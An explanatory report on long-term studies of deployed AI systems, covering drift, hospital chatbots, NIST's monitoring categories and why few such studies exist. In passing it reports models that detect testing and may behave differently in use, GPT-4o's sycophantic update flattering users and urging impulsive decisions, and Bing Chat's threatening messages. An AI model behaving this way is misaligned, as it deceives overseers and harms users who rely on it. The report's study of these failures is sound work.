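# Long-term studies of AI systems in use: safety, reliability and ethical performance over time

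## What a long-term study of an AI system is, and why one test is not enough

A long-term study of an AI system measures the same system, service or group of users repeatedly over months or years, following a plan the researchers set at the start. Researchers in medicine and the social sciences call this a longitudinal design. In most AI testing, by contrast, a developer or an outside team tests a model once, around the time of its release, and publishes a score. The score describes the system as it was that day, but people go on using it for months or years, while the developer updates it and new groups of users take it up.

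A deployed system is an AI model in real use, together with the software, instructions, safeguards and people around it. For example, several American health systems now run chatbots for patient questions. The one at Vanderbilt Health in Tennessee uses a large language model (a model that learns to produce text from very large amounts of existing text) from OpenAI. With each patient's question, the hospital's software also sends the model national nursing guidelines and the hospital's triage protocols, which are its rules for routing patients to care. Engineers call this technique retrieval-augmented generation. If the hospital replaces the model or edits the protocols, patients get a different system, even though its name stays the same.

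### Four ways of checking a hospital chatbot

Hartford HealthCare, a hospital group in Connecticut, offers its patients a chatbot called PatientGPT that explains lab results in plain language, flags possible drug interactions and answers questions using the patient's own record, according to the American Hospital Association's *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT* (2026). As part of adopting it, the group ran a governance review covering clinical, legal, safety and cybersecurity issues and validated the information the chatbot gives, the trade publication HealthLeaders reported. Such checks, when done before release, can keep a bad system away from patients, but they have limits. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), point out that pre-release tests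 mostly run in controlled settings, and that a model can answer the same input differently on different occasions. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in ordinary use.

A one-time audit examines a system that people already use. In early 2026 researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, audited ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot for consumers. They presented 60 short case descriptions from 21 specialties in 16 different contexts each, for a total of 960 conversations. Physicians had set the urgency of each case using medical guidelines. Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026) reports that the chatbot advised delayed outpatient care in 52% of the true emergencies. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical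 Triage*, the researchers warn that they assessed the system at a single point in time and that its performance may change as the developer updates it. Someone who reads the 52% figure nine months later cannot know whether it still holds.

Monitoring is the continuing measurement of a deployed system, usually so that somebody can act on the results. At Hartford, a second AI agent reviews PatientGPT's conversations for quality and safety and checks that urgent ones have gone to the right place (HealthTech, 2026). The group planned to invite more than a million adults to try the chatbot by the end of 2026, so some automated monitoring is probably unavoidable.

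Monitoring becomes a long-term study when it has a question, a comparison and a published method. For PatientGPT, the question might be whether the share of emergencies it misdirects rises or falls over two years. The comparison might be the hospital's nurse telephone line, or the chatbot's first months (the baseline). One longitudinal study of a hospital system, *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026), followed Scout, a tool that searches and summarises patient records at Duke University's hospitals, for 11 months. In that time, 2,635 users completed 80,465 tasks, and the busiest fifth of users accounted for 59% of them. The study examined adoption and use. Finding out whether Scout's summaries became more or less accurate over those months would require scoring a sample of them at several dates.

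People in the field do not use these words consistently. Participants in NIST's workshops asked how monitoring differs from an audit, and NIST lists the question as open. It is safer to look at what a team measured, and how often, than at what the team called its work.

### What changes after release

A deployed system's results can change for four reasons. Researchers often call such change "drift", whether it occurs in the system's inputs, behaviour or accuracy.

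The model or its settings can change. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and made it markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that before the release, the standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version in a comparison with the old one seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout.

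The settings around a model can matter as much as the model. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product: a lower default amount of reasoning, a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, and a new instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic's internal tests did not at first reproduce the decline. The API, through which outside software reaches the model directly, was unaffected, so a researcher who sent weekly test questions through it would have recorded no change while the product got worse.

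A system's inputs can change while the system stays the same. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across much of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but their software sometimes requests confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that requests for confirmation piled up, so some cars added to the congestion while they waited for a response. Waymo had introduced the procedure early in its deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages. A test with one dark junction would have missed the problem, which came from the number of simultaneous requests. A hospital chatbot that passes doubtful cases to a nurse could fail in the same way if a large drug recall produced many such cases at once.

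Users can change too. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified about a million messages with automated tools and found that the share unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Daily messages rose almost sixfold over the same year, from 451 million to 2.6 billion. The shift away from work came mainly from people in each cohort changing what they used ChatGPT for, and only a minor part came from newcomers. The mix of users also changed. About 80% of active users had typically masculine first names in the months after the launch in late 2022, compared with 48% in June 2025. OpenAI linked changing use to its sycophancy episode, saying that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. A flattering answer does more harm there than in response to a request to edit an email.

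Two measurements are weak evidence of a long-term trend, because a seasonal change can look like one. Anthropic (2026), in an Economic Index report on the use of its Claude models, found that personal conversations on Claude.ai rose from 35% to 42% between November 2025 and February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Coursework fell partly because students in some countries were on winter break.

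Last, the standard for judging the system can change. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, collected medical questions from Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence on a treatment and which reviewers update as new trials appear. Reviewers had changed their verdict on 512 of the 1,535 questions they had examined more than once. In 2011, for example, a review found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children; by 2019 the evidence supported a benefit, possibly a small one. A chatbot that kept giving the 2011 answer would have become wrong without any change in its behaviour.

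Vladika and colleagues also tested eight language models on the 512 questions, and the models gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time. This result is weaker than it looks because the models chose from three verdicts, so guessing would have produced the outdated one about a third of the time.

Giving a model the new guidance helps but does not fully solve the problem. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the old recommendation and the updated guideline for 1,709 revisions. The answers of the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reflected the revision in 98.0% of cases but incorporated it fully in only 77.9%. Full incorporation is a strict criterion, and 91.6% of its answers were clinically correct. Still, a hospital that loads a new guideline into its chatbot cannot assume that the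 advice has changed to match, and would have to test the chatbot again.

### Safety, reliability and ethical performance as measurements

All three words need a definition that somebody can count against.

A deployed system's safety is how rarely it causes or permits serious harm relative to its exposure, the amount of use in which harm could have occurred. One measure for the hospital chatbot is the share of true emergencies in which it advises the patient to wait. Reliability is how consistently the system does what it should across time, users and conditions. To measure this, the hospital could ask the chatbot the same 200 questions every week, each in five wordings, and count how often the advice differs. Ethical performance is how well the system's measured conduct meets a stated norm. One such norm is that the chatbot should miss emergencies equally often whether patients write in English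 or Spanish.

Whether an AI system passes an audit can depend on which norm the auditor applies. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported racial disparities in the tool's false positives, with Black defendants who did not reoffend labelled high-risk more often. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated across groups, so that a given score corresponded to the same observed rate of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. The same data could support both claims. Vadlamani and colleagues propose that auditors treat fairness and safety as constraints with explicit limits, and continually estimate the risk that a system is breaking them. They concede that this is easier for fairness,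 where regulation already supplies some numerical rules, than for safety, which many researchers still expect to recognise without an explicit definition.

When safety, reliability and ethical performance are measured separately, one can get worse while another stays the same. Suppose a chatbot handles 100,000 conversations a month, of which 1,000 are emergencies, and gives wrong advice in 5,000, including 50 of the emergencies. Six months later it still gives wrong advice in 5,000 conversations, but 200 of them are emergencies. Its accuracy is 95% in both months, but the share of emergencies it gets wrong has risen from 5% to 20%. Ethical performance can also worsen while safety holds steady. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 emergencies come from patients writing in Spanish, and the chatbot at first gets 10 of these wrong and 40 of the other 800, which is 5% of each group. If it later gets 40 of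 the Spanish emergencies and 10 of the others wrong, the total is still 50, but the error rates are 20% for Spanish and 1.25% for the others.

This happened with the GPT-4o update, when the measures OpenAI relied on looked good while the model's conduct grew worse on one that nobody was tracking. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) provides related evidence from medicine, although it compares set-ups rather than dates. It covers 34 models in six set-ups, from answering unaided to answering with retrieved documents. Giving the models clean evidence written by clinicians raised average accuracy from 73.5% to 94.1% and cut high-risk errors from 12.0% to 2.6%. Ordinary retrieval, the general kind that Vanderbilt's assistant uses, improved some measures but did not match that gain in safety. On every safety measure, the set-up explained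 more of the variation than the model family did. A hospital that rechecks its chatbot only when the vendor changes the model may therefore miss set-up changes that affect safety more.

### NIST's six monitoring categories

A team that wants to track more than accuracy needs a list of what else to track. The most systematic list so far is in the report by Rao and colleagues, which NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published in March 2026. The table lists the report's six categories, with an example measure for each from the hospital chatbot.

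| Category | Question | Possible measure for a hospital chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of emergencies it directs to emergency care |
| Operations | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Outages, and waiting times when many patients write at once |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, with output of high quality? | Share of patients who understand the advice correctly |
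| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Successful attempts to obtain another patient's record |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and rules? | Breaches of privacy law in handling records |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Change in how soon people without a regular doctor get care |

The authors drafted a set of categories from 23 papers, then revised it using categories that three language models proposed from the abstracts. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops: one for 33 experts from federal agencies, one for 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and one for 157 members of NIST's AI Consortium. (The report puts total attendance at over 250, though these figures add up to 216.) Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements into categories, which the authors adjusted after participants criticised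 the draft. Meanwhile the reading list grew to 87 papers, each of which described real monitoring or contributed to methods for it.

The list thus shows what practitioners and researchers talk about. It does not rank where deployed systems fail most, and the authors do not present it that way. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the literature, which the authors read as a possible sign that research has neglected the subject. Security took up a larger share of the literature. Participants also described obstacles to monitoring, including cost and the lack of correct answers to check against.

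Neither safety nor fairness has its own category in the list. A missed emergency would probably count under functionality, and unequal error rates could fall under compliance or large-scale impacts. Vadlamani and colleagues put fairness requirements and discriminatory outcomes in those two categories when they adapted the list for audits. A hospital could report something in all six categories and still publish no figure for missed emergencies, so the list is more useful for checking for omissions than for planning what to measure.

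Three questions remain for anyone who wants to know whether a system like PatientGPT stays safe and fair over several years. What would a study have to measure, for how long, and with what access? Which studies have done this for any AI system, and what did they find? Why are there so few such studies when so many AI systems are in daily use?

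## How much research follows AI systems after release, and why so little

Several teams have counted how much AI research deals with safety or with systems in use, and their figures differ widely. Safety makes up about 2% of AI research by one count, and 8.3% of the papers three large conferences accepted in 2026 by another. In a third count, the share is 12% for leading American universities and 16% for big AI companies. None of these teams counted long-term studies, so the evidence that such studies are missing is indirect. It suggests they are probably rare, at least in machine learning, but the reasons are much less certain.

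### What the counts measured

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) came closest to answering this question in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) from January 2020 to March 2025, each with an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. Many papers had authors at several institutions, so they credited each institution with a fraction of the paper, which gave the equivalent of 3,578 academic papers and 1,527 corporate ones. With help from a language model, they classed 1,178 of the 9,439 papers as safety and reliability research.

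They then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-stakes uses and risks, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. The search found 217 academic papers and 67 corporate ones, or 6% and 4%. These are shares of all the generative-AI papers, not of the 1,178 safety papers. Many of the matches were not safety research; only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers were.

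A keyword search can identify a paper's topic but not how the study was run. A paper enters the medical group if its abstract mentions a hospital, a clinician or health insurance, even if the researchers spent one afternoon testing an unreleased model. A two-year study of how a bank's chatbot treats customers with poor English might match none of the keywords. The 4% and 6% figures therefore show that few papers from these institutions mention certain risks, but not that long-term studies are scarce.

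According to a footnote in the same paper, the team asked two language models which of the testing and evaluation papers dealt substantively with issues after deployment. The answers ranged from about 15% to 35%, with many papers left unclassified. One model classified papers as "after deployment" if they involved real usage data, user studies or live monitoring. A single session with 20 users would meet that definition, so long-term studies are presumably a small part of the 15% to 35%.

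The sample also leaves out many likely sources of long-term studies. Duke University, whose hospitals produced the 11-month study of the record-search tool Scout, is not among the six universities. The team did not include system cards, the documents in which companies describe a new model's tests and risks.

Older evidence concerns what researchers valued. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, read 100 of the most-cited papers from two leading machine learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, drawn from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers marked each sentence that presented some property as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers and efficiency in 84%. One paper discussed possible negative impacts, and a second mentioned them. (The figure of 87% for performance, which *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI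 Ethics* (2022) repeats, comes from a 2021 version of the study.)

Birhane and colleagues deliberately chose influential papers to learn what the field rewards, so their percentages do not describe machine learning papers in general. Pairs of readers agreed only moderately on which values a paper expressed but agreed well on whether it discussed negative impacts, so the finding about impacts is more reliable. That finding is dated, however, because the newest of these papers appeared three years before ChatGPT. Someone proposing a new learning algorithm in 2008 usually had no deployed system to follow.

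In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) extended the method to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. They labelled 1,032 sentences by hand and used them to build word-list classifiers for ten values. The classifiers scored between 0.71 and 0.88 on a scale where 1 means no errors. Researchers in AI subfields such as computer vision stressed performance, novelty and the ability to generalise in their abstracts. Seven of the ten values became more common in AI abstracts over the decade, which the team took as a sign that researchers now state their values more openly. Because an abstract has room for only a few selling points, these results are better evidence of what researchers think will make a paper appealing than of what they studied.

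The widest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research worldwide. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* puts AI safety research at about 45,000 articles between 2018 and 2023, about 2% of all AI research. Annual safety output grew 312%, but AI research as a whole grew too. ETO calls its numbers estimates. It used a very broad definition of safety and a machine classifier that makes some false matches, and it covered only articles with English titles and abstracts.

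The fastest growth appears in a 2026 count of every paper accepted at ICML, NeurIPS and a third large conference, ICLR. A language model classed 2,328 of 55,794 papers from 2019 onwards as AI safety, based on their titles and abstracts. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 (nine papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers, before NeurIPS had taken place). Over all years, only 53 safety papers, or about one in every thousand accepted papers, fell under monitoring, compared with 657 on interpretability (explaining a model's outputs from its internal workings). Even those 53 may not all concern systems in use, since a laboratory method for spotting misbehaviour would probably fall under monitoring too.

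### Where the 9% figure comes from

In medicine, an often-cited figure is that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) include a plan for surveillance after deployment. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives this figure, but the finding in the 2024 review it cites is narrower. The review covered the FDA's public summaries for 692 AI devices that reached the market between 1995 and 2023, and 62 of those summaries (9.0%) included a prospective study for surveillance after the device went on sale.

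A public summary is a poor guide to what a company plans to do. In the same review, 62.8% of the summaries gave no sample size, which doesn't mean those devices were untested. The share of devices with a surveillance plan could therefore be well above 9%. Fewer devices, possibly far fewer than 9%, may have a finished long-term study, because summaries written at approval can describe only future studies.

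A newer census has a similar weakness. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) covers every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 2025. The researchers collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages and searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for device names and outcome terms. They could connect 34 devices to registered trials. Twelve of these had posted results, and three had trials whose main measure was a direct effect on patients, such as death, serious illness or loss of function. Summary pages from the time of clearance would rarely list a trial that began two years after a device reached the market, so this search was likely to miss studies that follow devices after release.

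The census also found peer-reviewed publications for only 12 devices, or 0.9%. But *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 39.4% of devices cleared up to July 2023 had results in peer-reviewed journals. The difference probably arises because Abulibdeh and colleagues traced publications from trial registrations, and most published tests of AI devices are not registered trials. Both figures can be right, but neither shows how many long-term studies exist.

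### Why the figures do not add up

The table puts the counts side by side.

| Count | Papers or documents | What qualified | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strauss and colleagues | 9,439 generative-AI papers from 11 institutions, 2020 to March 2025 | Safety and reliability, including bias | 12% of academic papers, 16% of corporate |
| Strauss and colleagues | The same | Keywords for high-stakes uses and risks | 6% of academic papers, 4% of corporate |
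| ETO | AI articles with English titles and abstracts, 2018 to 2023 | Safety in a very broad sense | About 2% |
| 2026 conference count | 55,794 papers at three conferences, 2019 to 2026 | Frontier AI and misalignment, with reliability and fairness in other classes | 0.3% in 2019, 8.3% in 2026 |
| 2024 device review | Public FDA summaries for 692 devices, 1995 to 2023 | A prospective study for surveillance after sale | 9.0% |

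ETO uses one of the broadest definitions of safety but reports the smallest percentage. It measures safety research as a share of AI research worldwide, whereas Strauss and colleagues looked at institutions known for their work on large models. The choice of which research to count in the total therefore seems to matter at least as much as the definition of safety.

Which studies are counted depends heavily on the definitions used. Suppose a two-year study examined whether a hospital chatbot misses emergencies more often when patients write in Spanish. Strauss and colleagues would probably count it as safety research, provided an author worked at one of their 11 institutions. In the conference count, it would fall under ethics and fairness rather than safety, and it would not appear at all if the researchers published in a medical journal. It would have appeared in the device review only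 if the chatbot were an FDA-authorised device and the company had described the study in its summary.

No team recorded whether a study was long-term, but their counts put an upper limit on how common such studies can be. At the three big conferences, only about one paper in a thousand deals with monitoring of any kind, so long-term studies must be a small minority there. Among company and university papers on testing, 15% to 35% deal with deployment at all, and long-term studies are probably a small part of those. The counts are of little help for medicine, transport and the social sciences.

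### Performance is cheap to score and easy to publish

One explanation for the shortage is that researchers choose studies that are cheap to run and that journals will publish. A computer can score a model on a thousand exam questions in an afternoon, but following the hospital chatbot requires people to review its conversations. If two clinicians each reviewed 400 conversations a month for two years, at ten minutes per conversation, they would spend 3,200 hours in total, more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person. Dolin and colleagues point out that after deployment the correct answers often arrive late, cost a lot or never become available. They were referring to systems that predict a diagnosis or a risk, whose output is easier to check than a chatbot's advice.

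Relying on what is easy to measure can also mislead. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that researchers neglect harms that are hard to measure. In their example, developers can find and train away openly hostile statements about a group fairly easily, but subtler associations remain in the same models. They also cite a 2024 finding that many tests of harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capability. Some of the growth in "safety" papers may therefore come from papers that mostly measure capability. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues held for NIST called the focus on what is easy to measure the streetlight effect, after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there.

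A second obstacle is that long-term studies may be hard to publish. *Position* (2024), which urges machine learning researchers to publish negative results, describes a field in which good performance is often enough to make a result worth publishing. It defines a negative result as one where the data fail to rule out the usual assumption of no effect. A long-term study of a well-run system will most likely find that little changed. A hospital would be glad to know this, but a reviewer who wants a new method or a higher score may not consider it worth publishing.

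There is decent evidence that researchers prefer to work on performance. Birhane and colleagues measured this preference by close reading, and Jiang and colleagues measured it at scale. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* argues that the preference reinforces itself, because researchers choose topics according to what earlier papers received credit for. This is plausible, but it is an argument rather than a measured result.

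If academics chose topics for citations alone, more of them would work on safety. According to ETO, the average AI safety article has 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. That average covers every kind of safety paper, though, and a few famous ones could account for much of the difference. It also doesn't show how often long-term studies are cited, which a researcher would want to know before deciding to spend three years following one chatbot.

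### What companies gain and lose

Companies make money from what their AI systems can do, and a finding of harm can drive away customers or lead to a lawsuit. Strauss and colleagues argue that this is why companies keep usage logs private. The logs could reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, so the researchers consider it rational for a company to withhold them. They also see signs that companies are publishing less overall. Public output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which had been moving from pure research towards its Gemini product.

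Casper and colleagues cite Bing Chat, a web assistant Microsoft released in early 2023 that sometimes sent users hostile and threatening messages. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and organisational decisions behind them. At the NIST workshops, one participant spoke of "incentives to shield from disclosure of socially useful, but personally disfavorable information".

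Strauss and colleagues did not test the explanation directly, but their counts allow a rough check. Misinformation is the subject of about 1.5% of the academic papers and 0.5% of the corporate ones, and the shares for medicine are nearly the same. Accuracy, which covers hallucinations and coding errors, is the subject of about 0.8% of academic papers and 1.6% of corporate ones. These differences are consistent with companies studying the failures that annoy paying customers. However, the corporate figures rest on only 8, 9 and 24 papers, and universities may write more about medicine because many have medical schools.

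Persuasion, sycophancy and addictive design are a harder test, because companies have the most to lose from bad results on these subjects. Academics and companies publish on them at almost the same low rate, 0.45% and 0.39% respectively. The keywords for this group include reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the task. Companies have technical reasons to study that, which may raise their share. Overall, the difference between 6% and 4% is too small to be the whole explanation. University researchers have no product to protect, yet they publish little more on these risks than companies do.

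Two things could explain the small difference even if the companies are at fault. Academics mostly lack access to company data, so they may be unable to do such studies even if they want to, and many have ties to industry. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point taken money from big technology companies or worked for them. Birhane and colleagues found that 79% of the influential papers they read from 2018 and 2019 had a corporate author or funder, nearly double the share ten years earlier. Neither figure shows that the money changed what anyone studied.

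Companies sometimes publish unflattering accounts of their own systems. OpenAI explained its sycophantic update, Anthropic the decline of Claude Code, and Waymo the cars that stalled in the San Francisco power cut. In each case the public had already seen the failure, so the company had something to gain by explaining it. Companies have much less reason to publish a slow decline that no customer has noticed, which is what long-term studies are best at finding. Commercial interests therefore don't seem to make companies hide everything, but they are a fairly convincing explanation of which results companies choose to release.

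Strauss and colleagues also offer an explanation that has little to do with money. Many people in AI safety worry most about future models that could act on their own and cause a catastrophe. If the danger lies in the model, it makes sense to study its training and internal workings before release. The conference count fits this explanation, since interpretability and alignment training (teaching a model to behave as its developers intend) make up almost half of all the safety papers. But the count fits equally well with the possibility that researchers choose these subjects because they can study them without a company's logs.

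### Time, approvals and staff

There is little evidence that short grants, degrees and product cycles hold back long studies, though they seem an obvious cause. Rao and colleagues list the "overhead of longitudinal tracking" among the barriers to monitoring, meaning the extra logging and the longer wait before a decline shows. One workshop participant said that outside evaluations are often one-offs. Neither point shows that funding periods are the cause. A doctorate commonly takes four years or more, so a two-year study would fit inside one, and medical researchers have kept some patient studies going for decades by renewing their grants. The short life of a model version is a more serious difficulty, though it mainly affects what a study should follow.

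The evidence on slow approvals is weaker still. It comes largely from one workshop participant, who complained that compliance had become "incredibly burdensome" and that months could pass before an organisation approved even a study exempt from full ethics review, or before a new employee could start work. The NIST quotations are near-verbatim notes from anonymous participants, so a reader cannot tell who was speaking or how many others agreed. The complaint may well be accurate, but it does not explain why long studies in particular are scarce, because a three-month delay does more damage to a three-month study than to a three-year one. Some long-term designs also avoid the problem almost entirely because they have no human subjects, such as sending the same 200 questions to a chatbot every week.

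Workshop participants repeatedly mentioned staffing problems, including trouble hiring qualified people and training the staff they had. One warned that an organisation with too few AI experts could develop blind spots and become overconfident. This evidence is also testimony, though several of the papers that Rao and colleagues reviewed make similar points about government agencies and security teams. A staff shortage probably affects long studies more than short ones, because somebody has to keep the measurements consistent after the people who designed them have left.

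### Nobody has to pay

Monitoring costs money, and for most AI systems no rule or contract requires anyone to fund a public study. Several NIST workshop participants named cost as a barrier. One said customers would have to ask for monitoring, since they otherwise had no reason to pay for an extra feature. Another wanted monitoring to become cheap enough to be practical, or companies to become willing to pay more for it. The workshop report gives no prices, so it is hard to judge whether likely sponsors can't afford a typical long-term study or just don't want to spend that much.

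Medical devices offer better evidence because their rules are explicit. Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, which requires the company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, the FDA recommends trials that follow patients forward in time but does not require them for these devices. New drugs, by contrast, need clinical trials that demonstrate safety and effectiveness before sale. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that investors in young companies care more about clearance than about proof of benefit, and that insurers often cover a cleared device regardless of the evidence on outcomes.

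Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 registered trials in their census, universities sponsored one, and one was a partnership. Twenty-eight of the trials used diagnostic accuracy or a similar technical result as their main measure, and nine of the 34 enrolled fewer than 100 people. Companies will evidently pay for studies that help them sell a device, but outsiders have not funded the other studies that are needed.

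Even so, the comparison with drugs is only suggestive, because drugs and software differ in many ways besides the rules. Abulibdeh and colleagues leave it to future research to rank the barriers they describe. The lack of a duty to pay for follow-up research seems the most likely to matter generally, because it would make each of the other obstacles harder to overcome. A paying sponsor could hire reviewers, wait for outcomes and publish an unremarkable result.

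### The case that the gap is smaller than it looks

One argument that the shortage is exaggerated is that the counts ended too soon after ChatGPT's release to include long studies of it. ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022. ETO's data end 13 months later, and those of Strauss and colleagues end 28 months later. A team that began studying ChatGPT on launch day, followed it for two years and spent six months writing up the findings would have finished too late for either count. New fields also tend to produce methods and one-time tests first. Safety papers at the three big conferences rose from nine to 999 in seven years, so many longer studies could already be under way.

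This argument works well for chatbots but fails for older systems. The FDA's list of AI devices goes back to 1995, and courts were using risk scores long before 2022. Growth in safety research also doesn't guarantee growth in follow-up. If monitoring stays at about 2% of safety papers, its share over the whole period, a conference with 1,000 safety papers will have about 23 on monitoring, and some of those will be laboratory work.

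A second argument is that companies already do this work but do not publish it. Strauss and colleagues, who are critics of the companies, accept that the companies collect exhaustive records of prompts, errors and user engagement. Hartford HealthCare uses an AI agent to review its chatbot's conversations. Manufacturers send the FDA reports that the public never sees, and Abulibdeh and colleagues concede that a lack of published evidence does not prove a lack of oversight. OpenAI's study of about a million ChatGPT messages shows how much a company can learn about change over time if it chooses to study it.

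Companies very likely observe far more than they publish. But having records is different from studying them, and one NIST participant thought the field should think harder about what it can learn from its usage data. A hospital choosing between two chatbots can't use results that companies keep private, and neither can a patient. Another participant asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance checks when there had been so many compliance failures. If companies are already doing this research privately, the problem is that they don't disclose it, and paying academics to run more studies would be an indirect way to fix that.

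The third argument is that performance research is often also safety research. A chatbot that understands symptoms better will miss fewer emergencies. In the comparison of 34 medical language models described earlier, clean evidence from clinicians improved both accuracy and safety. Even the finding that harmlessness tests mostly track general capability could mean that more capable models really are less harmful. Casper and colleagues interpret it as a fault in the tests, and the correlation alone cannot show which interpretation is right.

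In *Benefit-Risk Reporting*, 5.2% of AI devices had reported adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled, both lower rates than for other devices that took the 510(k) route. These figures offer some support for limited follow-up, since expensive studies are less urgent if harm is uncommon. However, a low rate of reports can also mean that few people noticed or reported the harm, which is more likely when software leaves something out than when an implant breaks.

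Systems that perform better also need follow-up. OpenAI's sycophantic update did well on the company's standard tests. A better model may also lead people to rely on it for more serious matters, where each remaining error does more harm. The third argument justifies spending on performance, but it provides no way to tell whether the expected gain in safety has occurred and lasted in a particular hospital.

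### Evidence that would settle the question

A direct count would be the simplest improvement. Researchers could draw a random sample of papers on AI systems in use, from medical, transport and social science journals as well as from machine learning. Two people could then record whether each study measured the same system on several dates, for how long, and against what standard. If 10 papers in a sample of 1,000 qualified, the true share would probably lie between 0.5% and 1.8%. That would be precise enough to show whether such studies are rare, but detecting a trend would require larger samples from several years. If the share rose along with the share of safety papers, that would support the view that the gap is closing by itself.

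The claim about private monitoring cannot be tested unless companies and hospitals disclose what they measure, how often and since when. They could do this without releasing conversations or results. These details would show whether a company has done most of a long-term study, for example by scoring a fixed sample of conversations every month since 2023, or has only counted complaints and outages.

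Testing the commercial explanation requires evidence about studies that people started but did not publish. If companies registered their long-term studies at the start, as medical researchers register trials, outsiders could compare the studies that began with those that were published and see whether unfavorable results were more likely to go unpublished. The device census found posted results for 12 of 34 trials, which hints at the problem, although some of the others may still have been running. A second test would be to give university researchers the same data that company staff use. If they then produced many more studies of persuasion or medical errors, lack of access was holding them back, but if they still published mainly about performance, academic rewards would be the better explanation.

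The effect of costs and delays is easier to measure, because universities and hospitals already hold the records. They could publish how long ethics approval took for short and long studies, how many planned studies never found funding, and why some studies stopped early. A funder could also offer several teams money for three years of follow-up, with a promise to publish whatever they find. If good proposals came in quickly, that would show that money had been the main obstacle.

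To test the claim that performance research takes care of safety, researchers would need to follow one service through several model upgrades and record, each time, its score on standard tests and its rate of serious errors in real use. A hospital could reasonably rely on the scores between occasional checks if errors fell whenever scores rose, but it would have to keep measuring errors if they sometimes rose while scores improved.

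## Choosing what to follow and what to compare it with

Before a long-term study starts, the team has to decide what to follow, which results would count as good or bad, and how to find out why something changed. For example, an imaginary advice charity with 24 local offices plans to have an AI assistant answer questions about welfare benefits in each office's web chat. The assistant will use official guidance and pass difficult cases to a human adviser. The charity wants to know whether the assistant stays safe, fair and accountable over two years. Its protocol (the written plan for the study) and all the numbers in it are invented, but GOV.UK Chat is a similar real service. Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS) has been developing it since 2023, and it answers questions about tax, benefits and visas from published government guidance.

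### What to follow

The narrowest choice is to follow a single frozen model version. Some developers offer dated snapshots that they promise not to change, and others publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. If results change while the model does not, something else must be the cause, such as a change in the questions or in the people judging the answers. But results from a frozen version are a poor guide to what claimants will experience once the charity has replaced it. The settings around a frozen model can also change, as they did in Claude Code.

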